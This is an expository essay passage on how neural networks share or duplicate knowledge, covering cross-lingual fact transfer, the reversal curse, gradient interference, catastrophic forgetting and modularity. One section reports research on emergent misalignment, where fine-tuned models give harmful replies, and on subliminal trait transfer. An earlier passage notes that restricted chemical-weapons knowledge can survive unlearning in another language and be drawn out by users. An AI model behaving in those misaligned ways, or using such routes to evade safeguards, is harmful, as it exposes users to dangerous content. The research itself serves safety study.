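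In their other study, they invented 15,000 people and presented the facts about them either as short biographies or as questions and answers. A model with 35 million parameters that read only the biographies could later complete 83.8% of the facts in them. When the model read both formats, its score on biographies fell to 51.5% if the formats had separate vocabularies and to 18.8% if they shared one. It answered the questions almost perfectly in both cases, so it used most of its capacity for the easier format.

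Sharing a vocabulary was therefore worse than isolation, although the two formats contained the same facts. The shared vocabulary caused interference but didn't save capacity. The extra input and output weights that come with a second vocabulary may explain part of the difference. But even the isolated model fell far below 83.8%, a drop it could have avoided by storing each fact once.

### Facts that don't cross

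Average error on text is a blunt measure, since a model could share its grammar and duplicate its facts. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured the facts directly. They invented 2,048 of them, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each appeared in each language during training. They then estimated

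100 × β_B / β_A

where β_A is the gain in accuracy in language A from one more exposure to a fact in that language, and β_B is the gain in accuracy in language A from one more exposure in language B. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in the other language is just as good, and 0% means that it is useless.

For two versions of English with separate tokens, the score was −2.6% in a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% in one with 7 billion, both effectively zero. It stayed at zero when both versions contained the same ordinary text. The two sets of token representations had much the same internal structure, and a single linear map could largely align them, but the model hadn't aligned them itself.

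Gaber and colleagues then forced each pair of matching tokens to share part of their representation. Sharing 20% gave a score of 8.6%, but sharing 50% gave 82.7%. This threshold might explain why training doesn't find the shared solution, because the first small steps towards alignment bring almost no improvement for gradient descent to follow.

When matching tokens only started out identical, they drifted apart during training and the score was 78.6%. This is worse than Howe and Wingate's result with the same technique, where the models matched the baseline. The two results are compatible if small differences between the tokens hardly affect performance on ordinary text but do affect the recall of rare facts.

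Real languages scored about as badly as the artificial ones. In the smaller model, English and Arabic scored 0.9% and English and Russian scored 1.9%. The best score at 7 billion parameters was 5.9%. Mixing words from both languages in one text raised the English and Arabic score to 2.2%, and rewarding similar activations raised it to 2.5%. Replacing each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary before training raised it to as much as 12.6%. That is fourteen times the original score, but most of the gap remains, so separate tokens can't be the only obstacle between real languages.

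### One direction or one language

A similar failure occurs within a single language. A model trained on a sentence stating that a certain woman directed a certain film can often complete the sentence from her name, but can't produce her name when asked who directed the film. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces it to next-word training, which rewards the model for predicting the film from the director but not the reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified one-layer model, that such training leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero.

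Other training methods hide words anywhere in a sentence, so the model also has to predict the director. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that this raised accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities from around zero to 45% in one model and 86% in another. Accuracy went back to zero if the training never hid the name that came first in the sentence. The researchers looked for a single stored fact behind both directions but didn't find one. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't reliably distinguish such pairs from pairs of different facts. The models seem to have learned a second entry for the reverse question, which would be another case of duplication, though a non-linear link between the two entries remains possible.

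Larger models can store nearly all the facts they are tested on and still have trouble recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95 to 98% of the facts when given the original context, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25 to 33% when asked ordinary questions. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reversed questions were especially hard, but when the models could choose from a list, they did as well on these as on direct questions. This doesn't prove that they stored the reverse direction, because a model with a list can try each name and check it in the forward direction.

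Models often struggle to recall in one language a fact they learned in another. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests this with questions about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. When a model answered correctly in that language, it also answered correctly in the others at most 67% of the time. Facts transferred much more easily between languages with the same script. Among Qwen 2.5 models, transfer improved little beyond 14 billion parameters, although larger models knew more facts.

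More recent tests still find the gap. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), the researchers removed every Persian mention of the people or things they asked about, and the model's transfer score from English to Persian was 39.9%. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports that even models that reason before answering are 13% less accurate when the question is in a different script from the source. Correct answers in both languages don't prove that the languages share stored knowledge, since *Skill Issue* (2026) notes that models have often stored such knowledge twice.

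These failures are compatible with the shared features in Claude because the two kinds of study measure different things. "Small" and "opposite" are concepts that appear constantly in every language. A fact about a Serbian monastery depends on a name, which the model has to recognise in another script before any shared concept can help. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* identifies the failure to match names as one cause of the gap, and teaching a model to consider different spellings narrowed it considerably.

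### Separation by accident

Compression rewards sharing, as argued in step 2b, but doesn't reliably produce it. Driscoll and colleagues found sharing in networks with ample capacity, while Howe and Wingate found duplication in networks with too little. The form of the data seems to matter more. Driscoll and colleagues' recurrent networks received the same kinds of input and gave the same kinds of response in every task, so a motif from one task was easy to use in another. Howe and Wingate's versions of English had no such link. Limited capacity may still help once the data provide a link, since translations worked only when there were many versions to store.

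Duplication is a form of separation, and it has both of the drawbacks that separation must have according to the argument from compression. The model uses extra capacity, and a fact learned in one form doesn't help with the other. These drawbacks are greater when the separated parts have more in common, and in these experiments they had nearly everything in common.

Duplication also puts the boundary in the wrong place for a developer who wants to restrict knowledge of chemical weapons, because it divides a subject by language, format or direction instead of separating it from other subjects. Deleting what a model knows about nerve agents in English could leave a second copy in Persian. A determined user can also get past the boundary. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash which language a fact came from raised its transfer score from 62% to 70% in tests by Goldman and colleagues, and *Cross-Lingual Exploration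 for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) improved recall in every model it tested by having the model search its memory in several languages.

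## How learning one thing changes another

Duplication keeps two bodies of knowledge separate, but the network has to learn everything twice. If it stores them in the same weights instead, training on one changes the other. For example, training a model on medicines may make it better at the chemistry of poisons or worse at spelling. Gradient descent produces both effects by the same mechanism, and we can use a short calculation to predict which one will occur.

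### One step, two effects

Let *L*_A be a network's error on task A. Its gradient, ∇*L*_A, is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases. A training step on A subtracts a small multiple η of this list from the weights. The step also changes the error on task B, by about

Δ*L*_B ≈ −η ∇*L*_A · ∇*L*_B

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is positive, the step on A also lowers the error on B, and if it is negative, the error on B rises. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) uses this sign to define helpful transfer and interference between two training examples. The product is the same in either order, so a small step on B changes the error on A by the same amount as an equal step on A changes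 the error on B.

If two tasks use entirely different weights, the dot product of their gradients is zero and learning one can't affect the other. Gradient routing is based on this idea. Tasks that share weights may help or harm each other, or have no effect if the contributions of different weights cancel out. Riemer and colleagues warn against preventing harm only by reducing sharing, because later tasks then gain little from earlier ones. Their method keeps the sharing and trains the network so that the gradients of different examples point in similar directions.

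Learning one task can change the output on another, even in a single linear neuron. The neuron's output is *w*·*x*, where *w* is its list of weights and *x* is its input. Suppose the inputs for tasks A and B are *a* and *b*, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. A gradient step on A changes *w* by a multiple of *a*, so raising A's output by 1 means adding *a* to *w*. This also raises B's output by *a*·*b*, which is 0.3. The increase can help or hurt performance on B, depending on what output B needed.

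| What B's output needed | B's squared error before | B's squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| To rise by 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| To stay the same | 0 | 0.09 |
| To fall by 1 | 1 | 1.69 |

In the middle row, B was already correct, so its gradient was zero and the formula predicts no change. But the formula only holds for small steps. Harm to a task the network has already mastered grows with the square of the step size, so correcting A by 0.1 instead of 1 would have given B an error of only 0.0009.

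To predict what a finished model will forget when they retrain it, people need to know how steeply its error on the old tasks rises as the weights move away from their best values, which mathematicians call curvature. *Drift and Dependence* (2026) compares gradients in a way that accounts for curvature. This method was better than a plain comparison at distinguishing tasks that help each other from tasks that interfere. The average alignment was about −0.5 on rotated images of handwritten digits, where the network retained its earlier tasks, and about −0.85 where the tasks interfered. Both averages are negative, so the degree of conflict was more informative than the sign.

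The order of training matters too. Suppose A's output should be 1 and B's should be 0, and both start at 0. Correcting A raises B's output to 0.3. Correcting B then lowers A's output to 0.91. Correcting A again raises B's output to only 0.027, and each further round reduces the errors to 9% of their previous size. The weights approach (*a* − 0.3*b*)/0.91, which gives exactly the right output for both tasks. The neuron can therefore learn both tasks even though their inputs overlap, and the interference comes from training on A while ignoring B.

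An engineer who knows *b* can reach the same weights in one step by removing the part of the update that lies along *b* and scaling up the rest. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) applies this idea to each layer of a network. It restricts new updates to directions perpendicular to the inputs the layer received during earlier tasks, so the layer's outputs for those inputs stay the same. An engineer who has examples of what should stay the same can therefore make a separate change despite the overlap. But this protection also blocks helpful transfer, so if B's output had needed to rise by 1, it would have stayed wrong.

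### Learning one task after another

Training a neural network on something new can abruptly erase what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. Early connectionists had expected only mild disruption. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen (1989) in which a network learned to add 1 to other digits without mistakes, then practised adding 2. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new practice, to 1% after ten and to 0% after fifteen. People who learned one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list forgot the first only gradually.

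These sums are close to a worst case because the inputs "1 + 4" and "2 + 4" look alike to the network but need different answers. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* analyses a simplified linear network and finds that similar inputs with dissimilar outputs are catastrophic both for learning the new task and for retaining the old one, while dissimilar inputs with similar outputs are fairly harmless. Training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents while still answering questions about pesticides also combines similar inputs with dissimilar outputs.

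A network that gives only wrong answers may still have most of its old knowledge, as with Bullinaria's damaged networks. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long networks took to relearn what they seemed to have forgotten, and found that relearning was often very quick. According to French, later work found that some forgetting is more thorough. Unlearning methods need to cause this more thorough forgetting.

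French traced most of the forgetting to overlap between internal representations and tried to reduce that overlap. His method strengthened the most active hidden neurons on each input and weakened the others, so that each item used only a few neurons. Networks then forgot much less, provided they didn't have too many items to learn. But they were also worse at generalising to new examples and at telling examples apart.

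McRae and Hetherington found a way to avoid interference without keeping all of a network's representations separate. They first trained the network on random samples from a highly regular domain. New examples from the domain then resembled what the network had already learned, and learning them caused no catastrophic interference. Language models are similarly pretrained on large amounts of text, which may be why they can usually learn a new fact without losing their grammar.

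### Two memories with different speeds

People forget far less abruptly than they would if their brains worked like these networks. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) propose an explanation in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*. In their account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly. It then helps to reinstate them in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changing the connections there a little each time. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact.

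The neocortex has to learn slowly because it mixes new experiences with old ones, much as the adding neuron alternated between A and B. Small changes that suit many experiences add up over time, while those that suit only one tend to cancel out. McClelland and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network that learned facts about plants and animals in mixed order. They then taught it only which categories a sparrow belongs to, such as "bird" and "animal", while it kept practising the old facts. The network gave sparrows a representation close to those of robins and canaries, and it correctly inferred what sparrows have and can do. In effect, the system combines this slow storage, where experiences overlap, with a fast store that keeps them apart.

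But having a hippocampus doesn't guarantee protection against forgetting. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second wait no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if they had never known it. Rats that had first learned both waits together could later switch between them quickly. Both groups had a hippocampus, so for rats at least, the order of training made the difference.

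Engineers use replay, which means storing some old examples and mixing them into later training. This works for knowledge that a developer wants to keep and has examples of, but it can't protect an ability that nobody thought to include.

### Similar tasks and opposite tasks

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, had people and small networks learn where six plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. In task A, a fixed rule linked the two locations, for example 120 degrees clockwise from summer to winter. Task B used six new plants, and its rule was either the same, shifted by 30 degrees, or shifted by 180 degrees. The learners then returned to task A, without feedback on the winter locations.

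With a shift of 30 degrees, the networks learned task B quickly, but when they returned to task A they applied B's rule to A's plants. Both tasks used the same plane in the hidden layer's activation space. With a shift of 180 degrees, the networks learned task B more slowly and then went back to A's rule without interference. The two tasks used separate planes at right angles to each other.

Opposite rules interfere least because they make the two tasks' full outputs perpendicular, so the network can store the tasks separately. The network outputs two points on a circle of radius 1, one for summer and one for winter. If two plants, one from each task, have the same summer location, their summer points agree and contribute 1 to the dot product of the two outputs. If the rules differ by 180 degrees, the winter points are opposite and contribute −1, so the total is 0 and the outputs are perpendicular.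 If the rules differ by 30 degrees, the winter points contribute cos 30°, or 0.87, and the total is 1.87 out of a possible 2.

People showed the same pattern on average, though those whose rule shifted by 30 degrees fell into two groups. Just under half carried the new rule back to task A. Holton and colleagues call them lumpers and the others splitters. Lumpers were better at applying the rule to a plant whose winter location they had never seen (accuracy 0.81, against 0.69 for splitters). Splitters were better at remembering the individual summer locations and which half of the study a plant had first appeared in (90% correct on the latter, against 76% for lumpers).

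The researchers could turn a network into either type by changing only the size of its initial weights. Networks with small initial weights represented both tasks in almost the same plane, while those with large initial weights represented them in planes about 75 degrees apart. The networks with large initial weights rarely applied the wrong rule to task A, but they scored only 0.59 on the plant without winter feedback, against 0.94 for those with small initial weights. This is direct evidence for part of the argument's conclusion, since separating two related tasks reduced generalisation even though the tasks and data were the same.

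Brains may behave similarly. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports interference in both people's brains and a network when two tasks had similar but not identical dimensions. When the dimensions were identical, the network learned faster if the tasks also had a similar structure.

### Does overlap itself cause forgetting?

None of these experiments varied the overlap between known features, but Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) did in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*. They built artificial data from 50 features, only a few of which were active at once. Their network classified the data after passing them through a layer with as few as five dimensions, so it had to store features in superposition. They trained it on several tasks in sequence, each with its own set of features, and replayed some old examples along the way.

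They measured the strength of a feature by the length of its vector *w*ᵢ in the narrow layer. To measure overlap, they took the direction *v*ᵢ of that vector and calculated

*S*ᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*w*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ)²

A feature's overlap is large when many other features point partly along the same direction. A fitted equation uses the feature's current strength, its overlap, and the time since it first appeared to predict how quickly it gains or loses strength.

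Features lost the most strength when they were both weak and heavily overlapped with others. Strong features were fairly stable even with a lot of overlap, and features became less fragile over time. Rarer features overlapped more, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but this didn't necessarily make the network forget them. If language models behave the same way, retraining one should mainly endanger knowledge that it learned very recently or saw very little in training.

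The measure of overlap depends on the lengths of the other features' vectors as well as the angles between them. If every vector doubled in length and no angle changed, *S*ᵢ would quadruple. The rise in overlap that Wasilewski and colleagues observed during training could therefore be partly a rise in strength. The terms in their fitted equation also varied between runs, although the main pattern of signs was stable. A feature's loss of strength doesn't always make the network less accurate, and they didn't test the effect on accuracy for individual features.

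### Doing two tasks at once

Shared representations can also make tasks interfere with each other after training. For example, a network might see a coloured shape and respond by speaking or by pressing a button. Its four tasks are to say the colour, press a button for the colour, say the shape, and press a button for the shape. If both colour tasks use the same representation of colour, the network has to learn that representation only once. But if the network has to say the colour and press a button for the shape at the same time, saying the colour activates the colour representation, which also feeds the buttons and so interferes with the choice of button.

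In *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures* (2017), Musslick, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on nine tasks. When tasks relied on more of the same inputs, the networks learned more similar representations for them and were worse at doing two at once. The researchers then chose initial weights that favoured shared representations. This harmed multitasking whether the tasks had much or little in common, but it helped learning more when they had much in common.

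For a simplified network, they derived a formula for the cost. The network has *M* kinds of input and *M* kinds of response. The designer divides the responses into *Q* groups, each with its own hidden units, so the network can do up to *Q* tasks at once. All the responses in a group help to train the same hidden units, which speeds up learning by a factor of √(*M*/*Q*). If *t* is the number of training steps needed to learn all the tasks, then

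*t*² ∝ *Q*/*M*

With 16 kinds of response, a network that can do four tasks at once takes twice as long to train as a network that can do only one at a time. A network that can do all 16 at once takes four times as long.

Adding neurons doesn't easily remove this limit. Musslick and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of tasks a network could do at once fell steeply as the tasks' pathways overlapped more, almost regardless of the network's size. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) finds that even modest sharing strictly limits how many tasks a network can do at once. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) observed the same trade-off in deep networks that process images. Even a network whose tasks started with no overlap made some errors when it multitasked, so sharing may not be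 the only cause of such errors.

The argument from compression covers only the disadvantages of separate representations. These results also show an advantage, which is that a network with separate representations can perform more tasks at once. It learns more slowly, however, and whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often the tasks have to run together.

### When narrow training spreads

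In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained chat model on computer code with security flaws. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave harmful replies to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored", an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with other narrow sets of harmful examples. They report that experts surveyed before the original publication had found such a result highly unexpected.

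The change inside the model can be small. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied the effect in a model with 14 billion parameters by training only rank-1 adapters on nine of its layers. Such an adapter measures the activations along one direction and adds a multiple of another direction to the output. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

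Forgetting is one possible explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to fine-tuning that erodes the model's earlier safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes both forgetting and the loss of safe behaviour to examples with unusually large gradients. Training a small language model on examples with moderate gradients reduced total interference between tasks from 37.1% to 8.5%.

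*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. The answers that users had rated worst made the models broadly misaligned, and those rated best did too, to a lesser degree. Good answers contain no bad behaviour to generalise, so some of the damage probably comes from forgetting.

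Forgetting can't explain everything, though. If fine-tuning only stripped away the safety training, the model should behave as it did before that training. Zhang and colleagues compared harmlessness scores from before safety training and after fine-tuning, question by question. The average correlation was about 0.3, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The quality of the chemistry answers also mattered, so the models learned something from the content of those answers.

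Why would a model that learns to give bad financial advice also behave badly on other subjects? Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found by measures of efficiency and stability that a model can learn to behave badly everywhere much more easily than on one subject alone. The adding neuron illustrates how this could happen. Suppose its output represents how harmful an answer is, A is questions about finance, and B is all other questions. Most questions have a lot in common, so suppose the cosine between *a* and *b* is 0.95 this time.

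Fine-tuning on A alone adds *a* to the weights. The output for A rises to 1, and the output for B rises to 0.95. A narrow solution also exists, with outputs of 1 and 0, but the smallest change that achieves it has a length of

1/√(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 3.2

The general solution has a length of only 1. The narrow one is less efficient, because it takes a change 3.2 times as large to get the same result on A. It is also less stable, because random noise in the input disturbs its output 3.2 times as much. If the training data contains only questions about finance, nothing pushes gradient descent toward the narrow solution.

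A developer could add a penalty for any change on B. With equal weight on both errors, the neuron would eventually reach the narrow solution, but slowly. Gradient descent corrects the sum of the two outputs at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.95 and their difference at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.95, which is 39 times slower. Both outputs therefore rise to about 0.5 first, then gradually separate. At a cosine of 0.3, correcting the difference would take less than twice as long as correcting the sum. These numbers only illustrate the tendency, because a language model is not a single linear neuron and can learn features that distinguish finance from other subjects.

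Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in real models. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for the training questions and for unrelated test questions in similar directions. The more a test question's activations had overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, the more similar the shifts were. Models that had learned the narrow data better also tended to behave worse elsewhere.

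They then tried to steer training towards a narrower solution with different step-size schedules. Some repeatedly raised the step size, which can push a model out of one solution and into another. No schedule clearly improved behaviour on other subjects while keeping error on the financial data similar or lower. They tested only one model on one dataset, and the schedules contained no information about other subjects. The result shows that training easily reaches the broad solution, but it doesn't rule out reaching a narrow one. Contrasting examples in the training data can confine a behaviour to one context. In the network of Hinton and colleagues, examples of gibbons and orangutans that disliked onions confined a liking for onions to chimpanzees.

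### Preferences carried by numbers

Bad financial advice and bad health advice are related, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that models can also pass on traits through data with no apparent connection to them, an effect they call subliminal learning. In one case, a model that preferred cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those sequences developed the same preference.

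The same mathematics shows how this is possible. Suppose that two copies of a model start with the same weights. Someone trains the first copy, the teacher, to love cats, which changes its weights by a small amount *d*. The second copy, the student, then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on number sequences. Let *J* be the table that records how each of these outputs responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by about η*JᵀJd*, and the component of this change in the teacher's direction has the sign of

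*d* · *JᵀJd* = |*Jd*|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the numbers are. If the teacher was changed by a small gradient step on text about cats, then to a first approximation the student's error on that text can't rise either. The error falls unless the teacher's change had no effect on how it writes numbers.

This argument only works if both models start with the same weights. If they don't, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to cats, and *J* describes the student's weights but not the teacher's, so the product can have either sign. The argument also assumes small changes, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The effect may well be weak or unreliable in many models.

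Where this transfer does occur, it undermines any attempt to separate knowledge by subject. A developer could remove every mention of cats from the number sequences, and a model trained on them would still acquire the preference. The two subjects are linked through the weights they share, so the text doesn't need to link them.

### Traces in unrelated text

Fine-tuning may also change how a model processes ordinary text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including models with emergent misalignment, the model that loves cats, and models with implanted false beliefs. They ran each model on 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

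These differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts had nothing to do with it. When the researchers translated the differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to that subject. Adding the difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice made it recommend high-growth stocks when asked for a joke. An AI agent that had this information and could ask each model five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with fifty questions.

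Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing "baking" all the time, and no example penalizes this. To test this explanation, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, so the trace had been making those predictions worse. In the third, predictions of ordinary text got slightly worse, but replacing activations along almost any direction had that effect.

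The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, even at one ordinary text for every ten training examples. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left few or no traces. Ordinary text works like task B in the alternating example, since it penalises changes that spread too far. It can also interfere with the intended change. In the smallest Llama model, the one-to-ten mix removed the traces almost completely, but the model also learned less of what it was meant to learn.

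## When separate modules are the efficient solution

Whether separation makes a network less efficient, as the argument from compression concludes it must, depends on which resource is scarce. A network can run short of neurons, connections between them, or active computation, meaning the work it does on each input, and a code that uses less of one may use more of another. Most of the evidence so far suggests that separation is inefficient. Rare features overlap in networks that are short of neurons, and the networks of Musslick and colleagues learned more slowly when they kept their tasks separate, though they could then perform more of them at once.

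Olah's example of coloured shapes shows how much the three can differ. The table compares three ways to use on-off neurons to represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes.

| Code | Neurons | Active neurons per object | Connections needed to detect "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per combination | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| One neuron per colour and per shape | 8 | 2 | 1 |
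| An arbitrary pattern per combination | 4 | 2 on average | A weighted sum usually can't do it |

Each code is the most efficient by one measure. The first uses the most neurons but the least activity, and it is the only one in which switching off a single neuron would remove green squares.

### The energy cost of mixing

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when a network that economises on activity gives each variable its own neurons. Their network is a linear autoencoder. It encodes a list of variables *s* as neural activity *z*, then decodes them without error:

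*z* = *W*_in *s* + *b*_in,  *s* = *W*_out *z* + *b*_out,  *z* ≥ 0

Activity can't be negative, as with the firing rates of real neurons or the outputs of ReLUs. The network has more neurons than variables, so neurons aren't scarce. The best network is the one that minimises

⟨|*z*|²⟩ + λ(|*W*_in|² + |*W*_out|²)

The first term is the average squared activity over the data. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance between the two. A code is modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable. This is separation by neurons, the strictest geometric grade.

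A neuron that can never go negative needs a bias large enough to lift its lowest input to zero, and that bias adds to its activity on every input. The theorem compares the biases that mixed and separate neurons need. First subtract the mean from each variable, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Call the result *s̄*. The best code is modular if and only if, for every list of weights *w* that mixes two or more variables,

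(min *w*·*s̄*)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ *w*ⱼ*w*ₖ⟨*s̄*ⱼ*s̄*ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (*w*ⱼ min *s̄*ⱼ)²

Each minimum is taken over the whole dataset. The left side is the energy a mixed neuron uses for its bias, plus a term for correlations between the variables. The right side is the energy separate neurons with the same weights would use for their biases.

The condition comes from comparing any code with a modular one that gives each variable the same total squared input weight. The penalty on input weights is the same for both codes, and the penalty on output weights is never larger for the modular one. Mixing can therefore help only by reducing activity, and the two sides of the inequality differ by exactly the change in activity. If the inequality holds for every *w*, each mixed neuron uses more energy than its modular replacement. If it fails for some *w*, a mixed neuron with weights ε*w* reduces activity in proportion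 to ε², but raises the penalty on weights only in proportion to ε⁴. When ε is small enough, the reduction outweighs the increase however heavily the network penalises weights, so λ doesn't appear in the condition.

### Cutting off a corner

Suppose there are two variables, *x* and *y*, with the following joint distribution.

| *x* | *y* | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | −1 | 12.5% |
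| −1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| −1 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | −1 | 25% |

Both variables and their product average 0, so the variables are uncorrelated. Suppose also that one input in a million has *x* = *y* = −1, which barely changes these averages.

In a simple modular code, one neuron has the activity *x* + 1 and the other *y* + 1. The squares of *x* and *y* both average 0.75, so each neuron's squared activity averages 1.75 and the total is 3.5. Suppose the squared weights of both neurons are reduced by a tenth and a third neuron is added, with activity √0.1 × (*x* + *y* + *b*). Because of the one input in a million, *x* + *y* can fall to −2, so *b* has to be 2. The total squared activity is then 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 3.7, which is worse than the modular code's 3.5.

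If that rare input never occurs, *x* + *y* never falls below −1, so *b* can be 1. The total is then 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 3.4. The weight penalty rises by only about 0.02λ, so mixing is better unless λ is above 5. If λ is larger, a smaller mixed neuron is better. The inequality gives the same answers. For *w* = (1, 1), it becomes 4 > 2 (true) with the corner and 1 > 2 (false) without it.

Trimming only the tip of the corner makes no difference. If the data extend down to the line *x* + *y* = −*c*, the mixed neuron is more efficient only when *c*² is below 2, or *c* is below about 1.41. Dorrell and colleagues also state the condition geometrically. For uncorrelated variables that both run from −1 to 1, the code is modular if a circle of radius 1 fits inside the outline of the data. If the variables are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse.

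Statistical independence guarantees a modular code because independent variables occur in every combination, including all the corners. But the variables don't have to be independent. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 1 on 45% of inputs, both −1 on another 45%, and have opposite signs on the remaining 10%, split equally between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their correlation is 0.8, but the best code is still modular because all four corners are present. For *w* = (1, −1), the inequality becomes 2.4 > 2.

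One input in a million can determine whether separate modules are the efficient solution, because the network has to decode every input perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some decoding error in exchange for lower energy use, the network ignored very rare inputs.

Let *x* be 1 when a passage involves chemistry and *y* be 1 when it concerns chemical weapons, and let each be 0 otherwise. Passages about chemical weapons always involve chemistry, so the combination *x* = 0, *y* = 1 never occurs. The inequality fails for a neuron that responds to chemistry without weapons. That neuron is mixed under the theorem's definition because it depends on both variables, although a developer might find it useful. The theorem covers only small linear networks, so we can only guess whether language models follow the same rule.

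The rule seems to hold for small non-linear networks. In one experiment, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region it was in and where in that region. Neurons specialised in one of the two answers only when activity and weights were penalised. Removing combinations of answers at the corners of their joint range caused heavy mixing, but removing those along the diagonal did not. Correlations that left the corners in place caused less mixing.

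The theory may also explain two conflicting findings about grid cells, neurons that help a mammal keep track of its position. Boccara and colleagues found that these cells' maps warped towards rewards, so the cells carried information about both place and reward, whereas Butler and colleagues found that the cells stayed purely spatial. In Boccara's experiment the rewards stayed in the same places all day, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. Butler's animals also foraged for randomly scattered rewards. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to report their own position and their displacement from a reward, using rooms with fixed rewards and rooms with randomly placed ones. The codes stayed modular unless every room had fixed rewards.

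### Changing goals and costly connections

A similar question arises in biology, since brains and gene networks contain many modules. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small logic circuits in a computer. One goal was (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is on. The circuits were not modular when the goal stayed fixed. Modules for the subproblems evolved when the goal kept changing but always combined the same subproblems, for example with OR in place of AND. A few mutations could then rewire the modules to suit each new goal.

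Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modules without changing the goal, by penalizing connections. Their networks took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and were scored on detecting whether both halves contained a pattern of interest. In one version of the experiment, only accuracy determined which networks reproduced. In the other, the total squared length of a network's connections also counted a quarter of the time. They ran each version 50 times, for 25,000 generations per run.

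| Measure | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations needed to adapt when AND became OR | 65 | 3 |

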